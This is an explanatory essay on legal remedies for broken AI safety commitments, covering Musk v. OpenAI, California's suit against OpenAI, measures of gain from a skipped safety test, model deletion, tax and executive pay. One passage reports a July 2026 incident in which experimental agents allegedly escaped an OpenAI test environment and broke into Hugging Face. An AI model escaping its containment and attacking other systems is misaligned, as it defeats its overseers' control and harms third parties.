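A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. The recipient may then use the property only for that purpose. Musk alleged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, raised money by promising that OpenAI would never operate for private profit and would share its research openly. He alleged that they then used what the charity had built to enrich themselves and their investors. A claimant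 can prove unjust enrichment without a trust by showing that the defendant received a benefit at the claimant's expense and that keeping it would be unfair.

OpenAI denied promising to remain a nonprofit forever. According to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI argued that Musk knew this and sued because he couldn't have sole control of the company. Its lawyers also told the jury that the donations came without conditions, and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

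Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had enough evidence to go to a jury, which meant only that a reasonable jury could believe him. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI's attempt to exclude Musk's damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (2026) describes the evidence as circumstantial and drawn from OpenAI's internal emails and Brockman's diaries.

### The expert's calculation

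In a January 2026 filing, Musk asked for between $79 billion and $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). DW reports that he wanted $65.5 billion to $109.43 billion of this from OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft. Some later accounts give a higher figure, such as the $150 billion in Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but Musk's next filing on remedies named no sum.

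These figures came from C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist whom Musk's lawyers hired. For OpenAI, Wazzan multiplied three numbers:

value of the for-profit business × the charity's share of it × the part of that share due to Musk

The business was worth $500 billion at the time, and Wazzan credited Musk with 50% to 75% of the charity's share. If his lower total assumes 50% and his higher total assumes 75%, he must have valued the charity's stake at $131 billion to $146 billion.

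The percentage mattered most, and it depended largely on judgment. Wazzan considered Musk's share of OpenAI's early funding, the stake the founders had tentatively planned for him when they discussed a for-profit company in 2017, and Musk's stake in his own AI company, xAI. Wazzan also credited Musk for non-financial help, such as recruiting and contacts.

Musk's lawyers compared him to an early investor in a startup, whose returns can be many times the original stake, although a donor to a charity has no right to a return. At the top of Wazzan's range, Musk would have received almost 2,900 times what he gave. Darrow estimated that refunding the donations with 7% interest would give Musk $61.3 million, or $69.2 million with compounding. OpenAI argued that he should get back no more than he donated.

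A refund would have been about a thousandth of Wazzan's lowest figure for OpenAI. If that is the most a charity's leaders can expect to pay, it will do little to stop them from abandoning a mission that keeps them from building a $500 billion business.

OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge to exclude Wazzan's calculation. They objected that he followed no accepted method, picked convenient factors and never showed which gains a particular wrong had caused. They also accused him of counting Microsoft's stake twice. Drew's *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk* describes a sceptical judge at the hearing, but her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) let Wazzan testify. She reasoned that valuing startups is unusual work with few settled methods, and that the jury could decide how much weight his choice of factors deserved. A damages expert may also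 assume that the defendant is liable and calculate from there. She could deal with any double counting after the trial.

The order allowed a jury to hear the estimate but didn't accept it as correct. The objection about causes is the serious one for deterrence. If OpenAI broke a promise, its gain from doing so is the difference between what it has now and what it would have had as a charity that kept the promise. A purely charitable OpenAI would probably have attracted far less money, but it would still have had staff, research and donors. Wazzan instead estimated how much of OpenAI's value was due to Musk, and that figure would be the same if OpenAI had kept its promise and grown just as large.

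### Who would have received the money?

Wazzan also treated the charity as the wrongdoer. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), when its lawyers asked him how much of the wrongful gain was the nonprofit's, he replied "All of it". He had calculated no wrongful gains for Altman, Brockman or OpenAI's other companies. If Musk had won on those terms, the charity would have owed him up to $109 billion for straying from its charitable purpose.

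On 7 April 2026, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk gave up any claim to money for himself in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026). He now wanted Altman and Brockman to hand their equity and other personal benefits to the charity, and Microsoft and others to return whatever they had gained at the charity's expense. He also asked the judge to remove both men from their posts, hold OpenAI permanently to its founding commitments and undo the for-profit conversion.

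This version fits charity law much better, because it would take the gain from the people who ended up with it. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion, but nobody had calculated what any of them owed. OpenAI called the change an ambush and objected that Musk was now suing on the charity's behalf, although the judge had ruled in 2025 that he had no standing to do so. It added that California law allows only a director, the attorney general or enough of a charity's members to ask a court to remove a director, and that Musk was none of these.

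In OpenAI's view of the law, any money Musk won for himself would come from the charity, and he was not the right person to sue on the charity's behalf. The verdict meant the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI was right.

### Too late

After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued after the legal deadline. They answered only the timing questions on the verdict form and did not decide the allegations themselves. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), she said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

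California generally gives a victim of fraud three years to sue, starting when the victim discovered the facts or should have. Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, so a fraud claim would fail if he had known enough by August 2021. OpenAI had publicly created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk maintained that he only concluded OpenAI was becoming a commercial venture in 2023, and hired lawyers then.

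Time limits exist mainly because witnesses forget and records disappear, which can leave a defendant unable to answer an old claim that it could have answered earlier. They also protect other people who make plans on the assumption that nobody will challenge an arrangement. For example, Microsoft put billions of dollars into OpenAI's for-profit arm after 2019, and employees accepted equity as part of their pay.

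Another reason for a filing deadline is that a claimant seeking the defendant's gains can profit by waiting. Musk would have had nothing to claim if OpenAI had failed, but he could ask for $109 billion once it was worth $500 billion. Without a deadline, a competitor could let OpenAI take all the risk and sue only if the business succeeded.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his warning that the verdict creates "a precedent to loot charities".

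He has a point about slow change. A charity can abandon its mission in steps, such as creating a subsidiary with capped profits, taking on a commercial partner and adopting a new corporate structure. Each step may look too small or ambiguous to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the direction is obvious, it may be too late to challenge the decisive one. Something like this seems to have happened to Musk. The 2025 restructuring was recent enough to challenge, but according to OpenAI, Musk's own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that his concern was with earlier ones.

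Changes that a developer hides are less of a problem in principle, because the deadline to sue for fraud runs from when the victim should have discovered it. That rule does little for a donor who could have followed the whole process in the news. Giving public enforcers longer to sue would help more. California already gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, and an attorney general has no competing company whose success might be a reason to delay suing.

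Musk announced on 19 May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear from press reports whether he filed the appeal. Even if he won it, he would still have to prove his allegations.

### The conditions for restructuring

State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI answers to those of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. It had planned to free the business from the charity's control but abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices. In October they let a revised version go ahead. California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware stated in a letter that it did not object.

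The main conditions concern who controls the company:

- The Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The chair of that committee may not sit on the board of the business, though he can attend its meetings.
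- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

None of these conditions sets a sum OpenAI must pay for breaking it. An attorney general would have to ask a court to order compliance and perhaps try to recover money for the charity. Suppose the committee told OpenAI to finish a safety test, but the business could earn $400 million by releasing the model anyway. Its managers would have no agreed penalty to weigh against that gain.

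The attorneys general could have required the business to pay the Foundation a multiple of the gain whenever it released a model against the committee's decision. They were in a strong position to demand this because OpenAI needed them not to object. Since the Foundation owns 26% of the business, it would bear about $26 of every $100 it received. The remaining shareholders, including Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, would bear the other $74, which would give them a reason to want the committee obeyed.

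Still, the conditions made one part of enforcement easier, because California has a signed agreement with OpenAI and wouldn't need to argue that a statement on a website was a contract. The threat of an objection also changed OpenAI's plans before the restructuring, which Musk's $134 billion claim did not visibly do. He asked the court in 2024 to block an earlier version of the plan, and the judge refused.

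Jurors in Musk's case learned almost nothing about the two agreements. Gonzalez Rogers let witnesses mention OpenAI's negotiations with the attorneys general, but not what the attorneys general had decided. Neither office was sending anyone to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have questioned them about the decisions. California's memorandum also states that it has "no impact on any other case".

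### California sues

On 16 November 2026, about a year after the memorandum, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. Bonta relied on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that protects rights the whole community shares. He did not sue for breach of the memorandum.

The case follows a July 2026 incident in which experimental AI agents got out of an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, but the parties dispute why it happened and what OpenAI had told people beforehand.

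In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but broke its own internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It allegedly ignored or missed warning signs for weeks and found out about the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it. Bonta also accuses the company of disclosing fewer incidents than it knew about and of withholding information from his investigators. No court has tested these allegations.

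OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This response does more to rebut the suggestion that OpenAI doesn't care about the problem than to rebut the charge of deception, which depends on what the company said before July and what it knew at the time.

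The suit is at a very early stage. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

### What California wants

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of money OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and orders to stop the practices and abate the nuisance.

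With two defendants, each violation could cost $5,000. The penalties would total $500,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted 100 violations, but $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million Californians who read a misleading statement. The complaint has the same uncertainty as New Mexico's case against Meta, where how violations were counted mattered far more than the penalty for each one.

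The profits may be harder to establish than the violations. OpenAI wasn't selling the experimental models when they escaped, so no revenue came directly from them. Bonta could argue that OpenAI saved money on safeguards and monitoring and released later models sooner because it didn't stop its experiments, or that customers paid for its products because they believed its assurances. Each argument requires comparing OpenAI with a company that had behaved better, and the early part of the complaint doesn't estimate the difference.

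Abatement means removing the nuisance, so its cost depends on the work required, not on the defendant's profits. California courts have sometimes ordered large payments for it. In a case over lead paint, a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. For OpenAI, abatement might mean better-isolated test environments and outside monitoring. Having to delay experiments until these are ready could cost the company more than the penalties.

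The Foundation, as a shareholder, will bear about a quarter of whatever OpenAI Group PBC pays, so a $400 million payment by the business would cost the Foundation roughly $104 million. Anything the Foundation pays itself comes entirely out of charitable assets. Bonta's office also has a duty to protect those assets, which gives it a reason to seek the money from the business rather than from the Foundation.

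Other states are making similar demands over harm to ChatGPT users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June 2026, seeking damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation. By the time California filed its case, at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT.

### A competitor and a public enforcer

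| | Musk v. OpenAI | People v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Came from Musk's own donations | Belongs to the attorney general by law |
| What the claimant must prove | Donations with a binding purpose that OpenAI betrayed, or fraud | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice, or a public nuisance |
| Who would receive the money | Musk at first, then the OpenAI charity | State and county for penalties, a state fund for profits, customers for restitution |
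| Main deadline | About three years for fraud | Four years for unfair competition |
| Time between the event and the suit | Five years from the for-profit subsidiary | Four months from the break-in |
| Outcome | Dismissed as late, 21 months after the federal filing | Undecided |

A competitor has advantages in a case like this. Musk could pay for years of litigation without a public budget, he knew OpenAI's early history, and his suit revealed emails, diaries and the size of Brockman's stake. Bonta, by contrast, complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with material it had already published.

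But a competitor may care more about damaging a company than about making it keep a promise. OpenAI said this was Musk's motive, and the judge considered xAI highly relevant to his credibility and financial incentives. Musk was also free to settle at any time. Darrow expected any settlement terms to stay confidential and estimated a reasonable amount at $20 million to $38 million. OpenAI could have paid that to end the case without restoring any part of its mission.

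A public enforcer such as California Attorney General Rob Bonta has an easier case to prove, because he doesn't need a donor, a contract or anyone who relied on OpenAI's statements, but his case may not be quicker. New Mexico sued Meta over the Cambridge Analytica affair in 2021, and the judge did not order the company to pay $25 billion until October 2026, with an appeal still to come. An attorney general also has to consider other cases and voters. Bonta's office declined to join Musk's suit in 2025 and accepted the restructuring that Musk wanted to undo.

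In November 2026 four nonprofit groups tried another approach by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. They allege in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. As private plaintiffs, the groups are asking for court orders and no money. To sue, they must have suffered a loss themselves, and California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it spent its own resources responding to the conduct. If the groups win, the companies may have to change how they work but will keep whatever they have earned.

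## How would the gain from a broken safety commitment be measured?

The developer in the example gains $400 million by skipping a safety test and releasing its model two months early. No line in its accounts would show that number. A court would have to calculate it:

gain = actual earnings − earnings if the developer had kept the promise

Nobody can observe the second amount, which lawyers and economists call the counterfactual.

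### Where the $400 million comes from

Suppose the developer had promised a test that would have delayed the release until 1 May, and it released the model on 1 March. These assumed figures would produce a gain of $400 million:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from the new model in March and April | $2 billion |
| Less: revenue the older models would have earned in those months anyway | $1.2 billion |
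| Less: computing to serve the extra $800 million of sales | $480 million |
| Plus: cost of the test it didn't run | $20 million |
| Plus: later profit from customers it would otherwise have lost, minus sales it merely made sooner | $60 million |
| Gain | $400 million |

The two sides could dispute every row. If the court stops counting on 1 May, the gain falls to $340 million, because this excludes later revenue from customers who arrived in April and stayed. But if it counts revenue from those customers for years, it will include sales the developer made because of later models. The court might sensibly stop counting when the next major model is released, since customers choose again then.

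The court also has to separate the new model's revenue from that of older models. Billing records should help. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the amount of data its models process, so the company presumably knows how much each model earned. Subscription revenue is harder to divide because one monthly fee can cover several models.

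Revenue can also understate the gain. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A developer that released early at a low price could win many customers from its rivals while its revenue barely rose.

The gain from some broken promises is easier to measure because breaking them opens a separate line of business. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had called advertising a "last resort". In August, the company said its advertising was on track to earn $1 billion in a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Altman's statement was hardly a safety commitment, but the gain from breaking a promise not to sell a model to a certain kind of customer would be measured the same way.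 The court could start with the sales to those customers, then deduct the cost of serving them and any business lost elsewhere.

### What would the test have found?

The table assumes that the model would have passed the test. If the test had revealed a flaw that took four months to fix, the developer would have released on 1 September, and its lead would have been six months instead of two. If the gain grows in proportion to the lead, the gain would be $1.2 billion.

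By skipping the test, the developer also avoids creating the evidence that would settle this. A court could order the test later, but only if someone has kept the model exactly as it was on 1 March. A legal duty to preserve released versions would cost little compared with the sums at stake.

A penalty meant to deter should be based on the gain the developer expected when it decided to break the commitment. If it thought there was a 20% chance that the test would cause the extra four-month delay, its expected gain was 80% of $400 million plus 20% of $1.2 billion, or $560 million. A penalty of only $400 million, because the model later turned out to be fine, would leave an expected profit even if punishment were certain. The best evidence of the expected gain would be the developer's own sales forecasts from before the release.

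### Who has to prove the number?

The developer holds nearly all the records, so the burden of proof could decide many cases. In *SEC v. First City Financial* (1989), a company had missed the ten-day legal deadline to disclose that it owned more than 5% of Ashland Oil. It kept buying shares at prices that would probably have been higher if the market had known. The court ordered it to give up about $2.7 million. An appeals court upheld the order and said the SEC needed only a reasonable approximation of the profits connected to the violation. The defendant then had to show that the approximation was wrong, and any remaining uncertainty counted against it.

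That case resembles an early release, since the wrong consisted of acting before a required step, and the profit came from the interval.

US copyright law puts even more of the burden on the wrongdoer. The copyright owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer must prove its costs and the part of its profit that came from other sources. If legislators adopted this rule for safety commitments, an attorney general could start at $2 billion, and the developer would have to use its own records to bring the figure down to $400 million. Without the rule, a developer with poor or missing records may pay less than one that kept good records.

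### How much of the profit came from the breach?

A model's sales also depend on its quality, the developer's brand and its salespeople, so measuring the gain from a broken safety commitment requires apportionment, which means separating the profit due to the wrong from the profit due to everything else. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), a studio had copied a play for its film *Letty Lynton*. The trial court awarded the playwrights all the film's net profits, about $587,000. An appeals court cut this to 20% because much of the film's success came from its stars and production, and the Supreme Court agreed. Expert witnesses had put the play's contribution at between 5% and 12%.

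With an early release, the court already removes most of the contribution of model quality, brand and salespeople when it subtracts what the developer would have earned by waiting until 1 May, because all three would have been the same then. Taking 20% of the remaining $400 million would deduct those contributions twice and leave only $80 million. Musk's expert, by contrast, divided up OpenAI's value without subtracting a counterfactual.

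If a court can't estimate what the developer would have earned without the breach, it may have to choose a percentage of the profit to attribute to it. The new model brought in $2 billion in March and April, which leaves a profit of $800 million after subtracting 60% for computing. Attributing half of that to the breach gives $400 million, while attributing a fifth gives $160 million. A judge couldn't determine the right fraction from the sales figures.

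Several breaches can produce the same gain. If the developer skipped two tests, and either would have delayed the release until May, running just one would have removed the whole gain. Charging $400 million for each breach would count that gain twice, although a separate fine for the second breach might still make sense.

### Developers that lose money

Where a court can take only net profits, a developer that spends more than it earns could argue that it has none to give up. At least two of the largest developers could plausibly make this argument.

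| Company, third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion | loss of $567 million |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | adjusted loss of $10.9 billion |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | $14.6 billion | profit of $2.8 billion |

The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and the SpaceX figures come from *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, and its AI revenue includes computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google, so its profit is weak evidence of how xAI's own models perform financially. Google and Meta make large profits from advertising.

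A company can report a loss for reasons unrelated to its safety commitments. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its third-quarter loss included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations, according to Nolan, and without them it would have made about $1.4 billion. Its profit margin was 15% when stock-based pay was also excluded.

Net losses are an even worse guide. Mowshowitz explains that most of Anthropic's net loss came from an accounting charge: the company had become more valuable, so it had to revalue notes that convert into shares. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. Under that accounting, a breach that raised the company's value would increase its reported loss.

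OpenAI's losses have a more ordinary cause in its research spending. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the company took in $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent $19.2 billion on research and development alone. According to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion, and supplying its products, mostly the computing to run its models, cost $3.5 billion. That left $2.2 billion, but research cost $8.6 billion.

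Deducting research costs would therefore eliminate almost any gain. It would also be a mistake in this example, because the developer had trained its model before it decided to skip the test, and the training would have cost the same if it had released the model in May. That expense cancels out when the two outcomes are compared. A company that loses $10.9 billion when it would otherwise have lost $11.3 billion has gained $400 million.

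The law partly supports this. Under the commentary to the *Restatement* on restitution, a wrongdoer generally cannot deduct overhead that it would have paid anyway. But a developer could still argue that training is a legitimate expense of selling the model. A statute could prevent that argument by defining the gain as the difference between the developer's financial result and what it would have been had the developer kept its commitment. A company could then owe money even in a year of losses.

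Benefits that don't appear as earnings for years, if ever, are harder to measure. A two-month lead brings in users, whose conversations and corrections may help train the next model. Researchers may prefer to work for the company that is ahead, and investors may pay more for its shares. A developer that sells below cost to win customers could show a loss on an early release that its managers consider a great success. A regulator could estimate what the lead was worth to such a company by looking at how much revenue it was willing to give up, or how much extra it paid for computing, to get ahead.

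### Simpler measures

Because the full calculation is so open to dispute, a court or legislature might prefer a simpler measure.

Measuring the gain by gross revenue avoids arguments about costs. The new model brought in $2 billion in its two extra months, five times the real gain. A $2 billion penalty would deter the breach if the chance of sanction were 25%, because the expected payment of $500 million exceeds the real gain, but it would be far too low if the chance were 10%. Courts limited to net profits couldn't order a penalty based on gross revenue without a new statute. Even revenue depends on accounting choices. Dina notes that Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

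In *The Best Welfare Point*, Sher (2017) proposes that when the profit from a wrong is difficult to determine, the court estimate it from the company's net profit margin (net profit divided by sales). Sher was writing about manufacturers that cause ordinary accidents. Applying Anthropic's second-quarter operating margin of 8.4% to the $2 billion from the early release gives a profit of $168 million, while the third-quarter margin gives no profit. Applying OpenAI's adjusted margin of −109% to the same release gives a loss of $2.2 billion.

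Avoided cost is the money the developer saved by not doing what it promised, here the $20 million for the test. This measure misses nearly all of the gain, because the developer gained mostly by avoiding the delay. A penalty of four times the avoided cost would be only $80 million. The measure works much better for a promise to spend money, such as the security upgrade that the developer saved $200 million by skipping. In that case the saving is the gain, unless the upgrade would also have delayed a release.

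Courts have dealt with much larger avoided costs in trade secret law. In *Syntel v. TriZetto*, a jury awarded a software company $285 million for the development costs a rival saved by taking its secrets. An appeals court threw out that award in 2023 because the secrets had kept their value to the company and the rival was under an order to stop using them. Courts may be similarly reluctant to make a developer pay what it saved by not running a test if it has since run that test.

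The same field offers a better model for delays. A company that steals a secret could often have worked it out lawfully in time, so it gains only a head start. In *Winston Research v. 3M* (1965), former 3M employees had used the company's secrets to build a rival tape recorder. An appeals court approved a two-year ban, roughly the time a legitimate competitor would have needed to develop a similar machine. A lead-time award likewise takes only the extra profit earned during the head start. For the skipped test, the award would be $340 million, made up of $320 million from sales and the $20 million saved.

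Courts in trade secret cases must estimate how long lawful development would have taken. A safety commitment may state the period itself, for example by promising two months of testing. If it instead promises testing until the risk is acceptable, the court would need evidence of how long similar tests had lasted.

The last option is to measure the gain as a share of the rise in the company's value. This could capture the benefits that earnings leave out, but company values are so large that a small error in them can exceed the gain. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) reports the company's value at the price Anthropic set for its public offering in November. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the opening trades briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion. The difference of about $500 billion is over a thousand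 times the gain in the example.

If an expert concluded that the early release had raised the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 1%, the award would be $15 billion. The actual gain of $400 million would raise the company's value by less than 0.03%, which no statistical method could detect among normal daily price movements. Most of the increase would also go to shareholders, and the company would receive cash from it only when it sold shares. Since the share price reflects expected profits, adding the $400 million to the increase in the company's value would count it twice.

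| Measure | Estimated gain from the skipped test |
|---|---|
| Full counterfactual | $400 million |
| Gross revenue for two months | $2 billion |
| Revenue × Anthropic's operating margin, second quarter | $168 million |
| Revenue × Anthropic's operating margin, third quarter | zero |
| Avoided cost | $20 million |
| Lead-time award | $340 million |
| 1% of a $1.5 trillion company | $15 billion |

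For a promised delay, the lead-time award is the most practical of the simple measures. It falls 15% short in the example because it leaves out customers who stay, but a safety margin could cover that. The shortfall would be much greater for a developer that gives its model away to build market share. Such a developer would probably have to face a minimum penalty that doesn't depend on profit.

### Destroying the model

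A regulator can avoid calculating the gain by making the company delete what it gained. The FTC has made companies delete models, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) defines it as the forced deletion of algorithms developed with illegally collected data, and quotes FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter's rationale that companies shouldn't profit from such data or from any algorithm built on it.

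The first target was Cambridge Analytica. As Gesser, Rubin and Gressel recount, the FTC ordered it in 2019 to destroy algorithms derived from personal information it had collected without the necessary notice and consent. The legal basis was deception under section 5 of the FTC Act. The firm was already bankrupt, so the order cost it almost nothing.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, was still in business when the FTC accused it, again under the ban on deception, of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photos from accounts they had deactivated. In 2021 the company had to delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model learns from its data, so a company that deletes only the data keeps much of the benefit.

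The 2022 case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo relied on a different law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Their weight-loss app had collected children's information without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The order, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), required the companies to destroy models "developed in whole or in part" with that information. They had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement.

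Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged innocent customers. Its December 2023 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the biometric data it had improperly collected and dismantle the AI tools built with that data, according to Locke Lord (2024). The FTC relied on its power over unfair practices, which Locke Lord considers harder to prove than deception. Of the four cases, this comes closest to a skipped safety test, because the FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. But the order to destroy the tools was still tied to improperly collected data.

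Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, and Cambridge Analytica put up no defence, so courts had little opportunity in these cases to decide how far the power extends.

Slaughter's rationale fits badly when a developer trained its model lawfully but released it too soon, since the same model would have been legitimate two months later. If the model would earn $5 billion in profit over the rest of its life, deleting it would cost the developer more than twelve times what it gained. According to a summary in the law journal Jotwell, Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion isn't really disgorgement and can have disproportionate consequences. Christina Lee, in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, would ask whether a remedy responds to the harm and how it affects everyone in the supply chain. Deleting a frontier model would disrupt every business that had built products on it, though those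 businesses had no part in skipping the tests.

Delay can also make deletion far too weak. Developers replace their models often, so an order that arrives after five years of litigation might destroy a model nobody uses anymore. If the developer has trained later models on that model's output, an order for deletion of anything derived from it "in part" could cover them too, which would make the consequences even harder to predict.

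Deletion makes more sense when training the model was itself the breach. If a developer promised not to train a model above a certain capability until it had better security, but trained one anyway, the model itself is the gain. Deletion may also be justified if late testing shows that no safeguard would make the model safe, but then the purpose is protection rather than removing profit.

For an early release, suspending the model until the developer has run the test is a closer match. Governments can do this quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 to comply with a federal directive against their use by foreign nationals. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Brings Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company announced their return less than three weeks later, after the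 Commerce Department lifted the restrictions. The directive was an export control, not a penalty for breaking a promise, but it shows that a frontier model can be taken off the market and brought back.

A two-month suspension would roughly cancel a two-month lead, and no one would have to estimate what the lead was worth. If the chance of being sanctioned were 25%, the suspension would have to last about eight months to deter, assuming the lost profit per month stayed the same. Customers would bear part of that loss, so a short suspension combined with a fine may be better than a long one.

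### Tax

A penalty that a company can deduct from its taxable income costs it less than the stated amount. US federal law generally forbids deducting money paid to a government, or at its direction, over a violation of law. The exceptions are restitution and the cost of coming into compliance, if the court order or settlement identifies the payment as such. Under Treasury regulations from 2021, disgorged profits can qualify as restitution when they go to the people harmed, but not when they go into the government's general funds. Damages that a business pays to private plaintiffs are usually deductible.

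At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a deductible payment of $1.6 billion costs a profitable developer about $1.26 billion. That still removes the expected profit from skipping the test, because the developer also paid tax on its $400 million gain and kept only $316 million. If the penalty isn't deductible, $1.26 billion is enough to cancel the gain at a 25% sanction probability, and the $1.6 billion calculated earlier is about 27% above that break-even amount.

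That margin disappears if the developer has no taxable income. It pays no tax on the gain, at least for now, so the penalty must be the full $1.6 billion even if the developer can't deduct it.

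## Can the executives who decide be made to repay?

If the developer in the example pays a $1.6 billion fine for skipping its safety test, its shareholders at the time bear the cost. The executives who chose to release early may already have collected a bonus, sold their shares and left. A board or regulator can still penalize them by cancelling pay they haven't yet received or recovering pay they have already received. US rules on cancelling and recovering pay mostly cover false accounts. British rules for banks also cover failures to manage risk, so they are the better model for AI.

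### A fine that misses the decision-maker

Olson points out that many details of the Cambridge Analytica affair came out nearly ten years before the $25 billion penalty against Meta. The penalty is about 1.4% of Meta's value, so someone who recently bought $10 million of shares would bear about $140,000 of it, while an executive who sold every share in 2020 would bear nothing.

Even executives who keep their shares may hardly notice a fine. Suppose the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, and its chief executive owns $100 million of the shares and will receive a $10 million award if the new model is out by the end of March. A $1.6 billion fine would lower the value of those shares by about $107,000. If the chance of a fine is 25%, the expected loss is about $27,000, which cancels the executive's share of the company's $400 million gain from skipping the test. The company then expects no profit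 from skipping it, but the chief executive still expects to be $10 million better off.

### Paid in shares, and often paid early

Senior people at frontier developers earn most of their money in shares. Most of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's $18 million in pay came as stock and options, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026). His salary doubled to $1.4 million in July. The board has also promised him and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, restricted stock units, which turn into shares once conditions are met. Some conditions require them to stay at the company, and others depend on its stock-market listing.

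An award vests when the employee no longer has to do anything to keep it. Employees of a private company often can't sell vested shares easily, so the large developers have arranged sales for them. About 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). Around 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others averaged $8.3 million. Only staff who had held their shares for two years could take part. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

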